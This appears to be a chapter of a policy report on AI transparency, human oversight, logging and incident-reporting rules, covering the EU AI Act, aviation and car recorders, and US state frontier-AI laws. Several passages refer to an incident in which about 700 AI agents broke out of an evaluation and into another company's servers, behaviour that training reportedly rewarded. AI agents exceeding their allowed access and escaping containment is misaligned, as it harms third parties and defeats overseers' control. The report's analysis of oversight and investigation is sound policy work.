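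Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It does not define "sufficiently", but it does require the instructions for use to state the accuracy that the provider found in testing and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A provider whose image model made far more errors in haze than in clear weather would have to mention haze. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system cannot explain its output can leave this out. The rule on accuracy is probably more useful to an operator than the rule on explanations, because explanations often failed to help people catch errors.

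Article 14 requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure. Stopping safely is difficult for a moving machine. The ferry began its turn towards the sandbank when the autopilot disconnected, so a button that only switched off the autopilot would have caused the same emergency.

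Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier find this wording hard to enforce and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A provider could try to comply by adding a written warning, which costs far less than the changes that reduced over-reliance in experiments, such as making people decide before they see the AI's answer.

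Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the power to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

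Providers show compliance through a conformity assessment, which they carry out themselves for most stand-alone systems. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the EU's request, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The people who write these standards will therefore heavily influence what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice.

Articles 12 to 14 cover the first two safety requirements, operator understanding and reconstruction, but barely address the third. The provider's instructions must warn about haze, but none of these articles requires the system to detect haze and alert the officer.

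### Aircraft and ships

The Act exempts AI safety components in aircraft, road vehicles, trains and ships from most of its provisions. EU institutions must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when they write detailed rules for each sector. If the ferry's image model counts as a safety component of marine equipment, the officer won't benefit from duties like those in Articles 12 to 14 until the marine rules include them.

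On 10 November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and acceptable ways of meeting them, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, quotes the agency's aim of systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". The consultation lasted three months. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. The specifications are a draft, and no airline or manufacturer has to follow them until EASA finishes this process.

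EASA's guidance, a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, divides explainability by who needs it. Operational explainability is for people such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who need a clear explanation, relevant to the decision, when they can use it. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifiers and investigators, who need to know how the model works and to have recorded data that can explain its behaviour later, so the guidance includes recording. It also calls for monitoring whether inputs are within the conditions the system was designed for, and for informing the user when operation becomes unsafe. EASA invited comments on a third edition until 12 August 2026.

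This guidance covers all three requirements, and its division by audience fits the evidence. A pilot in an emergency cannot use an attribution graph, and an investigator has little to test in a one-line alert. However, the guidance is voluntary, and a developer still has to decide how much explanation a pilot needs.

### Road vehicles

Cars have long carried event data recorders, a modest version of a flight data recorder that stores a few seconds of information around a crash, including speed, braking, accelerator position, seat belts and airbags. The EU has required one in all new cars since July 2024. US rules don't require manufacturers to fit one, but they specify what it must store if they do. In December 2024 the US regulator adopted a rule extending the pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20.

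These recorders show how the car moved but do not reliably show whether a person or the automation was driving. UN Regulation 157 therefore requires a second data storage system in cars that can keep their lane without the driver watching the road. This system makes a time-stamped entry when the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, is overridden by the driver, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Manufacturers demonstrate compliance to an approval authority before selling the car. A tester can trigger each of these events and check for the matching entry.

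Neither recorder's data would explain why the software made a decision. In Tempe, the first would have shown the car's speed and the late steering, and the second would have shown that the automation was driving. Neither has to store the changing labels, which are the most informative part of the Tempe record. Investigators had the labels because Uber's test car kept much more data than these rules require.

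### Incident reports in three US states

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws that regulate developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier developers. All three laws require developers to report certain safety incidents to state authorities. Developers must also publish the safety framework they follow if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and their models take a great deal of computing power to train. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an annual independent audit.

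California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It sets a 15-day reporting deadline and a maximum fine of $1 million, according to Eastgate Software's *U.S. AI Regulations in 2026* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

LaRoche objects that these laws require a report but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep. The text of SB 53, on CounselStack, supports him about the investigation. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report, and state officials may pass it on. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report, but does not have to. Early reports are often wrong. A company that had reported the Hugging Face attack from the first transcripts METR received could have left its mistakes uncorrected.

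The duty to report also depends on whether an event was a "critical safety incident", which each state defines differently. California's definition mostly concerns death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, while LawAI, a legal research group, found it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered a report under existing laws. A compliance officer would probably also struggle to decide within 15 days whether 700 agents breaking into another company's servers is reportable.

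These definitions may also become outdated. SB 53 has a state agency send the legislature recommended changes every year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this can work in California, which passes hundreds of bills a year, but not in Congress. A federal version would need an agency that could itself change the list of reportable incidents.

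A federal law could also replace state laws. In a March 2026 plan, the Trump administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Mondaq's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework*, which names SB 53 among the laws at risk.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities of the attack. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* cautions against concluding that European law works better, because its duty to report also has important limits. One limit is that an incident counts as serious only if it causes actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. If the ferry had stopped ten metres short of the sandbank, the incident would not have met that definition.

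### Proposals for independent investigation

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends changing most of this. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones, and the law would specify what data developers have to preserve. Developers would also have to make it easier to trace an agent to its owner, which Hugging Face could not do when it disclosed the attack. After an investigation, they would plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that they carried out the plan.

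According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts or rebuild the environment, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts.

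This is much more access than METR had at OpenAI. It would also test the claims that currently rest on OpenAI's word, such as its finding that training sometimes rewarded the behaviour.

Large developers no longer oppose all compulsory rules. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that in September OpenAI called for national requirements, including independent audits and incident reporting, and dropped its opposition to four California bills. The governor signed two of them, creating what AI Central describes as the first state framework for independent AI auditing. AI Central is suspicious of this support because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance teams more easily than small developers. The revenue threshold in the state laws partly addresses this objection, but it applies to the duty to publish frameworks, not the duty to report.

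Others doubt that the models are the right thing to investigate. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent incidents on faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards that have existed for years could have prevented. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, called the Hugging Face attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Better isolation would have stopped the attack, much as a second sensor would have stopped MCAS. But OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents, and other companies can learn which barriers failed only if someone investigates and publishes the findings. Thallam himself suggests that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime.

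Companies have a more practical worry that a candid report can become evidence against them. Mondaq warns that firms without audit logs may be exposed to enforcement, but a company could just as well decide not to keep logs because they could be used against it. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and honestly. Aviation's rule that investigations do not assign blame has a similar purpose, but pilots' complaints about criminal courts show that such protection can easily fail.

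### Confidential reports and a transparency scale

US aviation also has a confidential channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and hazards that did not lead to accidents. NASA has run it since 1976 and removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA generally does not penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days and it did not involve an accident or a crime. The system works partly because NASA has no power to punish anyone.

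The Shared AI Findings Exchange, a proposal of August 2026, takes this system as its model. Confidentiality will be harder to achieve in AI, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models and a few technical details could identify one of them. In aviation, with thousands of flights a day, a report about a missed altitude could concern almost any crew. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. The two very different estimates of over-reliance from NASA's database show why researchers should treat such numbers cautiously.

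IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering body IEEE, is meant to make transparency measurable. Alan Winfield, who co-proposed the ethical black box, led the group that wrote it. The standard sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of several audiences, including users, the public, certifiers and accident investigators. For users, a low level requires documentation, while higher levels require the system to answer questions such as "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if...?" A buyer could therefore demand level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators instead of asking for transparency in general.

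The levels measure which functions a system has, which is easier than measuring whether those functions work. A system could qualify for a high level with a "why" button that gives fluent but unfaithful answers. The standard would be more useful if it also required systems to pass a faithfulness test, such as the hint test for language models.

### Duties that an inspector could test

Some of these duties have a result that two inspectors would agree on, while others depend on words that nobody has defined.

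| Duty | What an inspector can check | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: keep logs for six months | Age of the oldest log | What most logs must contain |
| AI Act: state accuracy and what affects it | Rerun the tests in each condition | Which conditions are "foreseeable" |
| AI Act: be "sufficiently transparent" | Whether instructions exist | How much is sufficient |
| AI Act: let overseers "properly understand" limits | Training records | What they must be able to do |
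| UN Regulation 157: record takeover requests | Trigger one and read the entry | Little, but the entry may not explain the request |
| SB 53: report within 15 days | Date of the report | Which events count, in borderline cases |
| IEEE 7001: reach a chosen level | Whether the function exists | Whether its answers are true |

The duties that are easiest to check mostly concern records and deadlines. The hardest concern what the operator understands, so an inspector who checked only the easy ones could approve a system that keeps perfect logs even though its operator doesn't understand what it is doing.

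Regulators could replace the requirement that a system be "sufficiently transparent" with a performance test. They could show 50 trained officers one wrong label each during ordinary work in a simulator, and pass the display if at least 45 overrule the label. A display with which officers catch only 80 per cent of wrong labels would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing. A second group would need to see correct labels, because a display that led officers to reject every label would also pass the first test. Results from a simulator might not carry over to real work.

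An inspector could test logs in a similar way, by picking 20 past decisions at random and asking an outsider to establish from the log alone which model version made each one, what input the model received and what the operator saw. The provider would fail if the outsider could not do this, no matter how many months of logs it had kept.
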